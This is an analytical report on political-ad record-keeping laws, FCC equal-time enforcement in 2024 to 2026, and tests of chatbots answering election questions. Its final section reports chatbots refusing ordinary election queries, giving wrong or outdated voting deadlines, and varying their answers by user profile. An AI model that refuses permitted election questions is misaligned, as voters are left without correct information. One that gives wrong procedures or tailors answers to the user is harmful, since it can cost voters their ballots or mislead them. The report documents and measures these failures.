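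Judge Wilkinson's opinion focuses on incentives. A campaign wants to win, so it will usually put up with some paperwork to advertise. A newspaper's website runs ads for revenue and has little reason to prefer a political ad to any other. If the law adds costs and legal risks only to political ads, Wilkinson thought many sites would conclude, "Why bother?" Google had already stopped taking state and local election ads in Maryland, and several of the newspapers said under oath that they might have to do the same. A candidate for the state legislature said Google's decision had hurt his campaign.

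Maryland pointed out that the Supreme Court had upheld similar record-keeping duties for broadcasters. The Fourth Circuit answered that those duties rest on the scarcity of frequencies, which does not apply to the "virtually limitless canvas of the internet". It called the broadcast rules "too much a product of their technical circumstances" to serve as a general template. This is the most direct judicial statement so far on whether to copy broadcast election rules into other media, but the case was about newspapers, which have unusually strong protection under *Tornillo*.

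The Fourth Circuit also thought the law was poorly targeted. Maryland conceded that Russia had worked mainly through unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. Most of Russia's paid advertisements named no candidate, so the law did not cover those either. The court noted that the state could not identify any foreign-bought political advertisement on a news site, yet the law covered the *Cecil Whig*, a small local paper, in the same way as Facebook. The court suggested that Maryland could put the duties on the buyers of advertisements.

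The judges limited their decision to the newspapers that had sued, and they declined to discuss social media. *Breaking news the sky is falling* (2020), a post on the Maryland Appellate Blog, called the newspapers' claims about editorial control dubious, since the law did not apply to printed advertisements and required only facts about who had paid. That criticism is persuasive about editorial control but does not answer the court's point about incentives.

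According to the law firm Wiley's *Washington Post Wins Legal Challenge Against Maryland's Political Disclosure Law* (2020), the Honest Ads Act would require almost the same disclosures as Maryland's law. The bill's threshold of 50 million viewers would exempt the small newspapers that concerned the court, but the largest platforms would still have a reason to drop political advertising.

### Meta's defeat in Washington

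Washington first penalised Meta in December 2018, when the company had to pay $200,000 for giving incomplete answers to two people's requests for records. Shortly afterwards Meta said it would stop accepting advertisements about the state's candidates, elections and ballot measures. Some still got through its checks, because advertisers could place them without dealing with staff.

Between 2019 and 2021, the journalist Eli Sanders and two other people made twelve requests to Meta for political ad records. Meta did not dispute that its answers were incomplete. They lacked details such as exact prices, payment dates, the audiences targeted and the number of views. The trial court counted 411 ads with missing information, then doubled that number because one person's broad request covered the same ads as the other two people's requests. It imposed the maximum penalty of $10,000 for each of the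 822 violations and tripled the total to $24.66 million because the violations were intentional. Legal costs, also tripled, added $10.5 million.

In June 2026 the Washington Supreme Court upheld Meta's liability by six votes to three in *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Three justices would have left the fine unchanged, three would have halved it by counting each advertisement once, and three thought it unconstitutionally excessive. The fine stood because no majority agreed on a change.

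The six justices who found Meta liable disagreed about the constitutional test. Two of the three main tests that US courts apply to laws compelling disclosure, strict scrutiny and exacting scrutiny, came up in the broadcasters' 2025 case over foreign sponsors. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of achieving it, and few laws survive it. Exacting scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means.

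Deferential review is easier for a law to pass than either. Under it, the government may require a business to disclose plain facts about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. This test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about whether lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" had to mention that clients could still owe costs.

Three justices, led by Justice Whitener, applied exacting scrutiny because courts have long used it for campaign finance disclosure. They cited *McConnell*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the expanded political file for broadcasters, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. They said *McConnell* relied partly on the FCC's need for records to check whether broadcasters met their duty of fairness, which social media companies do not have.

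Justice Mungia and two colleagues preferred deferential review. They argued that exacting scrutiny exists to protect people who might be afraid to join or fund a group if their names became public. In their view, Meta was not such a group and was only being asked for facts about a service it sold. They did not think the political subject of the ads by itself required stricter review.

The three dissenters thought strict scrutiny probably applied, because the law singled out political speech and burdened a company that merely carried it. They did not decide the question, because they believed Meta was entitled to a trial even under exacting scrutiny. A records law for AI companies would face the same uncertainty, and whether it survived would depend heavily on which of the three tests a court chose.

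### The dispute over cost

The dissenters wanted a trial because the two sides' experts disagreed about the burden of complying. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000. Meta's expert, Steven Weber, thought it would be hard to identify the advertisements the law covered. Nearly 7,000 people had filed to run for state, judicial or county office in 2020, and no database listed all the candidates and ballot measures. The law also covered advertisements that appealed only "indirectly" for support. Software would need many labelled examples to recognise such advertisements, but a local candidate might run only a handful.

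Weber did not estimate the cost of any of this. Whitener, joined by two other justices, reasoned that vague claims could not justify a trial after two years of evidence-gathering, especially as Meta admitted that it could comply. The dissenters replied that no rule required a dollar figure. The audit of Facebook's errors suggests that the difficulty Weber described was real. But Meta already had to make similar judgements for its own library, and even if compliance cost several times the state's estimate, the expense would be small for a company of its size.

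The Maryland and Washington cases had different results partly because the Fourth Circuit was protecting newspapers, while Washington's justices were dealing with a social media company, Meta. The states' aims also mattered. Maryland had justified its law as a defence against foreign interference, but the law did little to address that problem. Washington wanted voters to know who was paying to reach them and why they had been targeted, and Meta held targeting data that the advertisers did not.

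The opinions also conflicted directly over platforms that stop carrying political ads. The Fourth Circuit regarded a platform's departure as harm caused by the law before it. The Washington Supreme Court's lead opinion called Meta's ban "self-imposed" and irrelevant, because the purpose of Washington's law was openness, not more ads. In November 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to resolve the conflict. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that states should not be able to make it "financially irrational" for platforms to carry political speech, and says that Google and others have also left Washington's market.

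### Whether record duties drive platforms away

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to keep a searchable repository of every advertisement they show, political or not. Each entry must include the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The platform must keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last appeared. Google and Meta continued to sell political advertising in the EU under this rule for about two years.

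On 10 October 2025 a second law, the EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, began to apply. It requires a label on each political advertisement and a notice stating the sponsor and the amount paid. It also restricts the use of personal data to target political messages, generally requiring the person's explicit consent, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Google complained that the law's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably and that dependable data on local elections did not exist. Weber had argued much the same in Washington.

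Platforms have left political advertising in Maryland, Washington and the EU around the time new political advertising laws arrived. The timing is good evidence that the laws influenced their decisions, but it does not show that record-keeping was the main reason. The EU regulation also limits targeting, which is much of what platforms sell to campaigns. In Washington, Meta left just after paying a penalty, and the trial judge believed it simply did not want the public to see how its advertising worked.

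Some companies have stopped selling political ads without any such pressure. Twitter banned them worldwide in 2019, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that the audience for political messages should be earned rather than bought. Political ads also bring platforms little revenue. Mark Zuckerberg said that year that he expected politicians' ads to make up less than half a percent of Facebook's revenue in 2020. A company can give up that much revenue to avoid controversy, regardless of the record-keeping requirements.

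Broadcasters have kept selling political time under heavier rules. Many sell it even to state and local candidates, whom they could refuse, because they value the revenue. *Pity poor Meta, suffering so in WA* (Dudley, 2026), a newspaper column, makes the related point that Meta refused obligations that other media companies also face. The comparison is not exact, since newspapers and stations sell far fewer advertisements and have no data on which individuals saw them.

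Record-keeping duties therefore seem most likely to make a company stop carrying political material when they apply only to that material, it brings in little revenue, and the company is free to drop it. All three conditions would hold for a chatbot's election answers, and some AI companies already refuse political advertising. The Digital Services Act avoids part of the problem by covering every advertisement, so a platform cannot escape the duty by dropping political ones.

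A platform that bans political ads does not remove all of them. In Washington, the trial court counted 254 ads from 2019, after Meta's ban had begun. Le Pochat and colleagues found the same problem during Facebook's temporary US ban around the 2020 election. Advertisers kept running political ads without declaring them, so the public had less information about those ads than it would have had without the ban.

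## Renewed enforcement of the candidate rules, 2024 to 2026

On 2 November 2024, three days before the presidential election, Kamala Harris appeared briefly on NBC's *Saturday Night Live*. Because a comedy sketch is not news, Donald Trump had a claim to comparable time, and NBC gave his campaign time within two days. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, called the appearance "plainly designed to evade" the rules. His objection had some merit, because a rival normally has a week to claim time and Trump had only three days. But as Terry and Ugland (2026) point out in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, there was no violation once NBC had offered Trump time.

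The FCC received a complaint about the sketch anyway, along with two others about broadcasters' handling of the campaign. Columbia Journalism Review's *A plea for institutional modesty*, an open letter to Carr, recounts that the agency dismissed all three a few days before Trump's inauguration. Jessica Rosenworcel, its departing chairwoman, said the FCC "should not be the president's speech police". After Trump made Carr chairman, the FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that oversees broadcasting, withdrew the dismissals, saying only that it had issued them prematurely.

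### The January 2026 notice

On 21 January 2026 the Media Bureau published guidance on late-night and daytime television talk shows. The bureau said many broadcasters had wrongly concluded from the 2006 ruling on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno* that interviews on any similar programme were exempt as genuine news.

The FCC restated its three-factor test for a bona fide news interview. The programme must be regularly scheduled, the broadcaster or an independent producer must control it, and choices must be based on news value. These factors closely follow the conditions that Congress's negotiators set in 1959. The FCC said that partisan purposes, "such as an intention to advance or harm an individual's candidacy", would disqualify a programme.

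The bureau took a new approach to its own precedents, writing that each exemption covers only the programme that asked for it, as that programme existed at the time. It also gave reasons to discount the 2006 ruling in particular. FCC staff, not the commissioners, had made it, and it was the first to exempt a late-night talk show. It contradicted the commission's 1960 decision about Jack Paar. It also depended partly on Leno's relationship with Governor Schwarzenegger, and Leno has since left the programme. The bureau added that it had seen no evidence that interviews on any current talk show would qualify, and it encouraged stations that wanted certainty to petition for a ruling.

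This last statement was odd because the bureau's predecessor had exempted *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, in 2002, and the show was still running. The notice does not mention that ruling, but the words "as it existed" left the bureau free to argue that the show had since changed.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that staff guidance "does not change the law". That is correct, but the guidance did change the risk for stations. The FCC had never required them to ask for a ruling in advance, and most relied on past decisions about similar shows. *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that the bureau had offered no way to measure whether a programme has partisan motives. Since the duty falls on local stations, a station manager in Houston has to judge the motives of a network's producers.

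The test of motive is subjective, as Congressman Moss warned in 1959. For decades this helped broadcasters, because the FCC deferred to their judgement. In 2026 it helped the FCC instead, because a station could not easily prove good faith.

### The interview that moved to YouTube

Less than a month after the notice, Stephen Colbert interviewed James Talarico for *The Late Show* on CBS, but the interview did not air. Talarico was seeking the Democratic nomination for a US Senate seat in Texas. According to Mediaite's *High-Ranking Senate Dem Demands Answers From Paramount*, Colbert said he could not show the interview in the 16 February episode because of Carr's threats to enforce the rule against talk shows.

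CBS denied prohibiting the broadcast. It said its lawyers had advised the programme that the interview could entitle two other candidates, including Representative Jasmine Crockett, to equal time, and had suggested ways to provide it. The programme instead put the interview on YouTube, which the rule does not cover, and promoted it on the air.

In a letter to Senator Richard Blumenthal, Carr (2026) quoted CBS's statement and called the reports of censorship a hoax. He wrote that the FCC had not blocked anything and that he had learnt of the dispute only after the interview was public. He added, without citing evidence, that many people believed Colbert and Talarico had staged the affair to gain an advantage over another Democrat.

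Accounts differ over who made the decision, but they agree that the lawyers raised equal time and that the interview was then kept off broadcast television. CBS would have owed time to only two people, far fewer than the 133 other candidates who worried network lawyers during California's 2003 recall election. Before January the network could have relied on the Leno ruling, so the notice is the most likely reason for its caution. Crockett gained nothing, because she could not claim equal time in response to a YouTube video, while Talarico got both the interview and the publicity about it. He won the seat in November.

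### The inquiry into *The View*

Talarico had also appeared on *The View*. On 11 February the Media Bureau sent a letter of inquiry to KTRK, an ABC-owned station in Houston. *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026), another Wiley alert, reports that the bureau asked whether KTRK had recorded the appearance in its political file and whether the show was a genuine news interview programme.

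Whether the interview needed an entry depends on whether the programme was exempt, because an interview on an exempt programme does not count as a use. If the exemption did not apply, Talarico's rivals would have needed the entry to learn that they could claim time.

In a second letter, on 26 March, the bureau ordered KTRK to petition for a new ruling. ABC and KTRK did so on 7 May, arguing that the 2002 ruling "remains in full force and effect", as CBS News reported. On 22 May the FCC (2026) invited public comment on the petition. It asked whether *The View* qualifies and whether its producers choose guests for their news value or to help particular candidates. It also asked whether the equal opportunities statute is constitutional, either in general or as the FCC would apply it here. If the FCC rules against ABC, the network could challenge the statute in court, and perhaps also *Red Lion*,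 the 1969 decision that let the government regulate broadcasters more heavily than newspapers.

Civil liberties groups focused on fair warning. The Future of Free Speech (2026), in a joint comment with the American Civil Liberties Union and others, argued that due process requires a regulated company to be able to tell what the agency expects of it. The groups said that because the FCC had left the 2002 ruling in place for 24 years, it could not punish a station that had relied on it in good faith. This argument is strong against a penalty for the Talarico interview but weaker against a ruling that applies only to future interviews, because an agency may change its position if it gives notice and reasons.

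*United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry Comments* (UCC Media Justice, 2026) also supported the exemption but asked the FCC to reject part of ABC's request. In July, ABC made a broader argument, that the Constitution does not let the government "sit in an editor's chair" and decide which programmes are legitimate news (quoted in Noveck, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, 2026). If that were right, the FCC could not apply the exemption at all, because it has to decide which programmes are genuine news when a rival complains.

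More than 77,000 public comments had arrived by then, and ABC said that an "undeniable majority" supported the show. The comments are a poor guide to public opinion because ABC had been asking its viewers to write in. Bloomberg Law's *ABC Launches Ad Campaign Challenging FCC Amid License Review* (2026) reports that the FCC called ABC's campaign "misleading".

In mid-July, *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's "The View" Is Not a News Program*, an item on conservative broadcaster Sean Hannity's website, relayed a report that the FCC was about to rule against the show. By late November, more than four months after the comment period closed and three weeks after the midterm elections, the FCC had not announced a ruling.

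### The case against the show

Carr (2026) argued in a letter to Representative Yvette Clarke that Congress, not the FCC, created the equal opportunities rule and that the agency has no right to ignore it. He had told Blumenthal that the rule lets the people, not "media gatekeepers", decide elections, and that he would follow any change Congress made. He also accused President Biden's FCC of using its powers politically, for instance by considering a petition against a Fox station's licence over material that allegedly appeared on Fox's cable channel.

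Carr is right that the rule is binding law, but the same statute contains the news exemption. To decide whether *The View* is exempt, the FCC needs evidence about why the producers choose their guests.

In June 2026, the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, gave the FCC evidence of what it called overt bias on *The View*. NewsBusters' *MRC President David Bozell Hands FCC Receipts on The View's Overt Bias* (2026), which the group published itself, summarises the submission. The group counted 128 guests aligned with the Democrats and one Republican on the show in 2025, and 27 and one from January to April 2026. It also quoted the co-host Ana Navarro telling viewers who wanted to check the president's power that "they have got to vote Democrats in November, period".

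The ratio is lopsided enough to be hard to dismiss, even if the group classified some guests too freely. But it counts guests' political leanings, while the rule protects a candidate's rivals, and most guests with political views are not running for office. Navarro's remark would not trigger the rule either, because the rule has never covered commentators, so the remark is relevant only to the show's motives.

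The group's best evidence is a statement by the executive producer, Brian Teta, before the 2024 election. He said the show would not ask Trump for an interview, but that he expected Joe Biden to appear soon. The third factor concerns decisions like this one, about whether to invite a named candidate. The decision could still have been based on news judgement or on how the interview would go, and the FCC would have to decide what the reason was.

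### Fewer candidates and untouched radio

The inquiry appears to have changed which guests *The View* booked, even without a ruling. In *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, an analysis for the news site Semafor, Tani (2026) found that the show hosted no candidates in competitive midterm races between February and early July. It had long been a regular stop for campaigns. In 2025 two candidates for mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani and Andrew Cuomo, appeared on it, though the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, did not. In 2026 it still booked politicians who were not on the ballot, including Vice President JD Vance.

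Comparing the show's guests before and after the inquiry opened could mislead, since a network source told Tani that the show always preferred celebrities and national figures. But Tani also learnt that when Mamdani's representative proposed that he appear with two congressional candidates, Darializa Avila Chevalier and Claire Valdez, the staff wanted only the mayor. They gave several reasons, including caution about candidates while the inquiry was open. ABC's lawyers later told a court that the show had stopped hosting candidates in the months before the election. The refusal is better evidence of self-censorship than most of what the FCC collected against the fairness doctrine in 1985, because it shows who lost an appearance and why.

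The candidates Mamdani wanted to bring were Democrats, so the inquiry kept some Democrats off the air without putting any Republicans on. The rule can produce more speech only if stations let a first candidate appear.

Television was also the only medium under pressure. Carr said in January that talk radio was not a target of the notice. Terry and Ugland argue that the FCC is enforcing the rule unequally by pursuing late-night and daytime television but not talk radio. The statute covers both television and radio, Wiley's lawyers thought the guidance would logically apply to both, and one of the exemptions now in doubt was for Howard Stern's radio show. Since conservatives dominate talk radio, the distinction favours them.

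The comparison is limited because the rule does not cover hosts' own opinions. Whether there is unequal treatment therefore depends on how often radio hosts interview candidates and whether those candidates' rivals get time. Tani reports that some Republicans fear a future FCC could use the same reading against conservative radio.

### ABC's licences

On 28 April 2026 the Media Bureau ordered ABC's eight stations, including KTRK, to apply to renew their licences within thirty days, years ahead of schedule. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the FCC had not used this power in more than half a century and had never used it against all of a network's own stations at once.

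Carr told Clarke that the order came out of a year-long investigation into whether Disney, ABC's owner, had discriminated by race or sex in its diversity programmes. He said that Disney's answers had been deficient and that the FCC had not singled the company out, since it had also called in the licences of another company, Bridge News. The Bridge News order was dated 27 April, one day before Disney's.

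Disney sued in August, claiming that the FCC was reviewing ABC's licenses to punish it for what it broadcast. The government replied that only a federal appeals court could hear challenges to FCC orders, according to Shridhar's (2026) case summary, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan rejected that argument and blocked the license review while the case continues. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that she found ABC was likely to prove retaliation.

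She relied largely on the officials' own statements. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions. The speech he resented included jokes by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, remarks by the hosts of *The View* and the moderation of a 2024 presidential debate. She also found that Disney had answered the FCC's questions in the diversity investigation, contrary to Carr's account. She wrote that early renewal proceedings "create a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

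The ruling is a preliminary finding about retaliation. AliKhan did not decide whether *The View* is a news programme or whether the equal opportunities rule is constitutional, and she accepted that the FCC may enforce the law. But the ruling matters for how the candidate rules work in practice, because an inquiry about one interview has force when it threatens a broadcaster's licence. ABC's lawyers listed several decisions they said the network had made under that pressure, including putting Kimmel's own interview with Talarico on YouTube. The administration has also pressed AI companies over alleged political bias, but those companies hold no licences that the FCC could call in.

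### Discounts for party money

While the equal time disputes continued, FCC staff also applied the lowest unit charge, the cap on what stations may charge candidates close to an election, more widely. In a notice at the end of March 2026, the Media Bureau wrote that besides a candidate's ordinary purchases, the cap covers advertising by candidates' committees that raise money jointly with others, such as a party, and advertising that a party buys in coordination with a candidate. The bureau maintained that this was already the law, and on 13 August it refused a request from the Television Bureau of Advertising, a trade group for local stations, to reconsider.

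The change lets parties buy many more ads with the same money. If a station's capped price is $700 a spot and its market price is $1,000, a party with $7 million can buy 10,000 spots at the capped price but only 7,000 at the market price. The stations bear the difference. Gomez objected that the FCC was forcing them into a "fire sale" in their most profitable season, even as it argued that they needed relief to compete with technology companies.

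Four Democratic candidates for Congress challenged the wider discount in court. Their motive was probably competitive, since a discount reserved for candidates is worth less to them once their opponents' parties can get it too. Winslow (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Blocks FCC's Political Ad Rules*, reported in late August that the Fourth Circuit had sided with them. The ruling would have kept the wider discount from taking effect on 4 September, when the 60-day window before the election opened.

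That day the Supreme Court let the new rates take effect, according to Law360's *Justices Let FCC's New Campaign Ad Rates Take Effect*. The courts also considered whether the commissioners had to review their staff's decision. Challengers must ordinarily take a staff decision to the full commission before going to court, so a bureau can put a policy into effect while its opponents wait. The Fourth Circuit ordered the FCC to carry out that review, but on 8 October the Supreme Court put this ruling on hold as well, Law360's *High Court Puts 4th Circ. Political Ad Rate Ruling On Ice* reports. The parties therefore kept the discount for the last weeks of the campaign, under a staff notice that the commissioners had never voted on.

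## Chatbots as a source of election information, 2023 to 2026

In 2026, a station that interviewed James Talarico risked an equal time claim, but a chatbot could describe him to any Texan who asked, and its provider owed his rivals no equal time. None of the FCC's disputes that year concerned voters' questions to chatbots. How much this difference in treatment matters depends on how many voters ask such questions, how accurate the answers are and whether the answers change votes.

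### The first tests

Outside groups began testing chatbots on election questions in 2023. The European research groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's Copilot about that year's Swiss federal election and two German state elections. They described a "systemic problem" of errors and evasive answers, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*.

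Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports on an American test from February 2024, in which most of the expert testers rated about half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, called the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win.

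Some companies responded by having their chatbots answer fewer election questions. For a Reuters Institute factsheet, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) put 100 questions to three chatbots in the two weeks before Britain's general election of July 2024. ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. Copilot was also refusing election prompts by then. Stanusch and colleagues found major inconsistencies between languages in how the companies applied these blocks. Refusing to answer avoids giving voters wrong deadlines but also withholds correct ones.

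Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept answering election questions, and in the summer of 2024 it gave users wrong ballot deadlines for several states. Five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, complained to Musk in an open letter that August. Grok then began showing a link to the government site Vote.gov with its election answers. No law required the change, and the officials could pressure the company only through publicity.

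*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were refusing fewer questions about the 2026 midterms ahead of the vote.

### How many voters ask, and what they ask

The best early figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information. The resulting paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), cautiously describes this as the share that "may" have looked for information relevant to their vote.

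Figures from 2026 American polls range from 8 to 21 percent, mostly because the polls asked different questions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, and 8 percent, equivalent to more than 20 million people nationwide, said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents an AP-NORC poll in which 21 percent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The higher figure includes people who planned to use AI but may not have done so.

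*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports a third poll, a May survey of 1,892 people weighted to match registered voters. Fifteen percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21 percent among voters under 35 and 8 percent among those over 65. By race, it was 21 percent among voters of colour and 12 percent among white voters.

Caucus AI argues that a group this size could decide close races, but that would require the chatbots' answers to push many of its members in the same direction. The poll also found that 9 percent of voters who had not chosen a party for Congress planned to ask a chatbot, a lower share than among other voters.

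According to the same article, 4 percent of voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18 percent in 2000 and 29 percent in 2004. By that comparison, voters' use of chatbots in 2026 was roughly at the level of their web use in 2000.

Counts of chatbot users leave out people who read AI answers without seeking them out. In the Caucus AI poll, 62 percent of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often places an AI summary above its results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 60 percent of American adults say they read such summaries.

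A 2026 poll with the Rainey Center, described in the newsletter Anchor Change, asked people who had used AI for political information, or might do so, what they would use it for. The most common answers were summarising news or political topics (44 percent) and checking facts (43 percent). Some voters also want help deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and finished voting in less than half an hour. He called it the most informed voting he had ever done.

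### Wrong dates and missing steps

States United, a group that promotes fair elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In autumn 2025 its researchers asked how to register in six states and when those states' primary and general elections were. They found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. In January and February 2026 they asked about three states, adding questions on polling places, postal voting, vote counting and candidates' names, and found no factual errors in 402 responses.

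When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT still omitted declared candidates 88.9 percent of the time. Much of this was due to Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and filing had not closed. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers, but in 88.2 percent of answers about the nearest polling place. The researchers explain that a chatbot has to send voters to the official lookup tool because it does not have their address.

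A more demanding test, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), found many more problems. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, put 2,400 prompts to six models. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote fifteen ordinary voting questions and five loaded ones, and asked them all in English and Spanish with web search switched on. Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

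In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were right about the main point but were vague or left out something, such as a required step, without which a person could lose their vote. About 6 percent were out of date and 6 percent were wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish |
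|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 points lower |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | More than 20 points lower |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 points lower |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | More than 20 points lower |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 points lower |

The ISD researchers chose states with recent changes to election law or a history of controversy, so their results do not represent the whole country. They asked each question only once per model, state and language, so a gap of two or three points between models means little, but a gap of 25 points is probably real.

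*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics contained outdated or wrong information, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

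OpenAI's model also came first in the ISD test, so its lead does not depend on one group's method. Claude did poorly in both tests. Anthropic's published evaluations measure different things. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8 percent of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful requests that the model should refuse and half legitimate ones that it should carry out. A model could pass that test and still give a voter last year's deadline. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95 percent of the midterm questions Anthropic asked it, but ISD ran the same model with web search available and still judged a third of its English answers inadequate.

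ISD tested every company's models except Meta's through developer interfaces, which do not necessarily include the system prompts and election safeguards of the consumer apps. Its results for Claude are therefore a better guide to what a deployer, such as a newspaper that builds a question-answering tool on Sonnet, might get than to what a voter sees on Anthropic's own website.

The studies' error rates differ partly because the studies counted different failures. States United marked an answer inaccurate only if a checkable fact was wrong, and it asked about basics that official websites state plainly. ISD also counted answers with omissions that could lead to a rejected ballot. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an even stricter standard from the company Forum AI, whose experts failed 90 percent of election answers for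 inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which top chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent. A voter guide contains many facts, so it has more chances for an error.

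Chatbots answered election questions worse in Spanish than in English in both of the tests that covered Spanish. ISD rated 55 percent of the Spanish answers accurate and complete. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32 percent of its voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Companies can address this gap more easily than most errors because they can measure it by asking the same questions in both languages.

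### False claims about elections and foreign affairs

Chatbots were much better at rejecting false claims than at answering questions about local procedure. All six models in the ISD test usually rejected the false premises in loaded questions about topics like noncitizen voting and voting machine tampering, and none endorsed them more than 4 percent of the time. Gemini and Muse Spark hedged in about a fifth of their answers.

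NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a similar result and compares chatbots with ordinary search engines. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took fifteen false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

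Six chatbots answered the thirty questions in July. On average they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing mostly failed to.

In reply, Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and that few people ask such questions. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results, and the failed queries NPR had shared with it stopped producing a summary. Meta said it built protections into every stage, Anthropic said it welcomed outside feedback, and OpenAI pointed to its published rules for how its models should behave. SpaceXAI, as Grok's maker is now called, did not respond.

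Google's point about rare questions is fair, since few voters will ask about a Ukrainian monastery. Microsoft's response shows a weakness of one-off tests, because a company can suppress the answers that a tester complains about and leave everything else unchanged. This is one reason Metaxa and Engler (2026) want outside monitoring to continue between elections in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*.

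Fact-checkers write about famous falsehoods, and chatbots can find their articles. A county's new rule on ballot drop boxes may appear only on one official page that nobody has linked to. This probably explains much of why chatbots answer questions about famous falsehoods better than questions about voting procedures. If so, a provider could improve its procedural answers by getting better data from election offices, as OpenAI has tried to do.

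### Answers that vary with the user

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), led by the computer scientist Sarah Cen, asked twelve models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. The models' answers changed when the prompt described the user's background, and they also changed over time. According to Fortune (2025), after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent", while Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers did not claim that the news caused these shifts.

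Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes 2026 research at MIT by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. Berinsky said that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source. But the team stressed that it was still developing statistical methods for its data and that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. The research is therefore stronger evidence that answers vary than it is of how much they vary or which candidates benefit.

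To show that a model's answers depend on who is asking, researchers have to repeat each question many times for each kind of user and check whether the answers vary more between kinds of user than between repeated attempts. States United tried a simple version of this, using a Google account with a history of browsing sites that question election results. The comparison failed because Google changed its format for election answers during the study.

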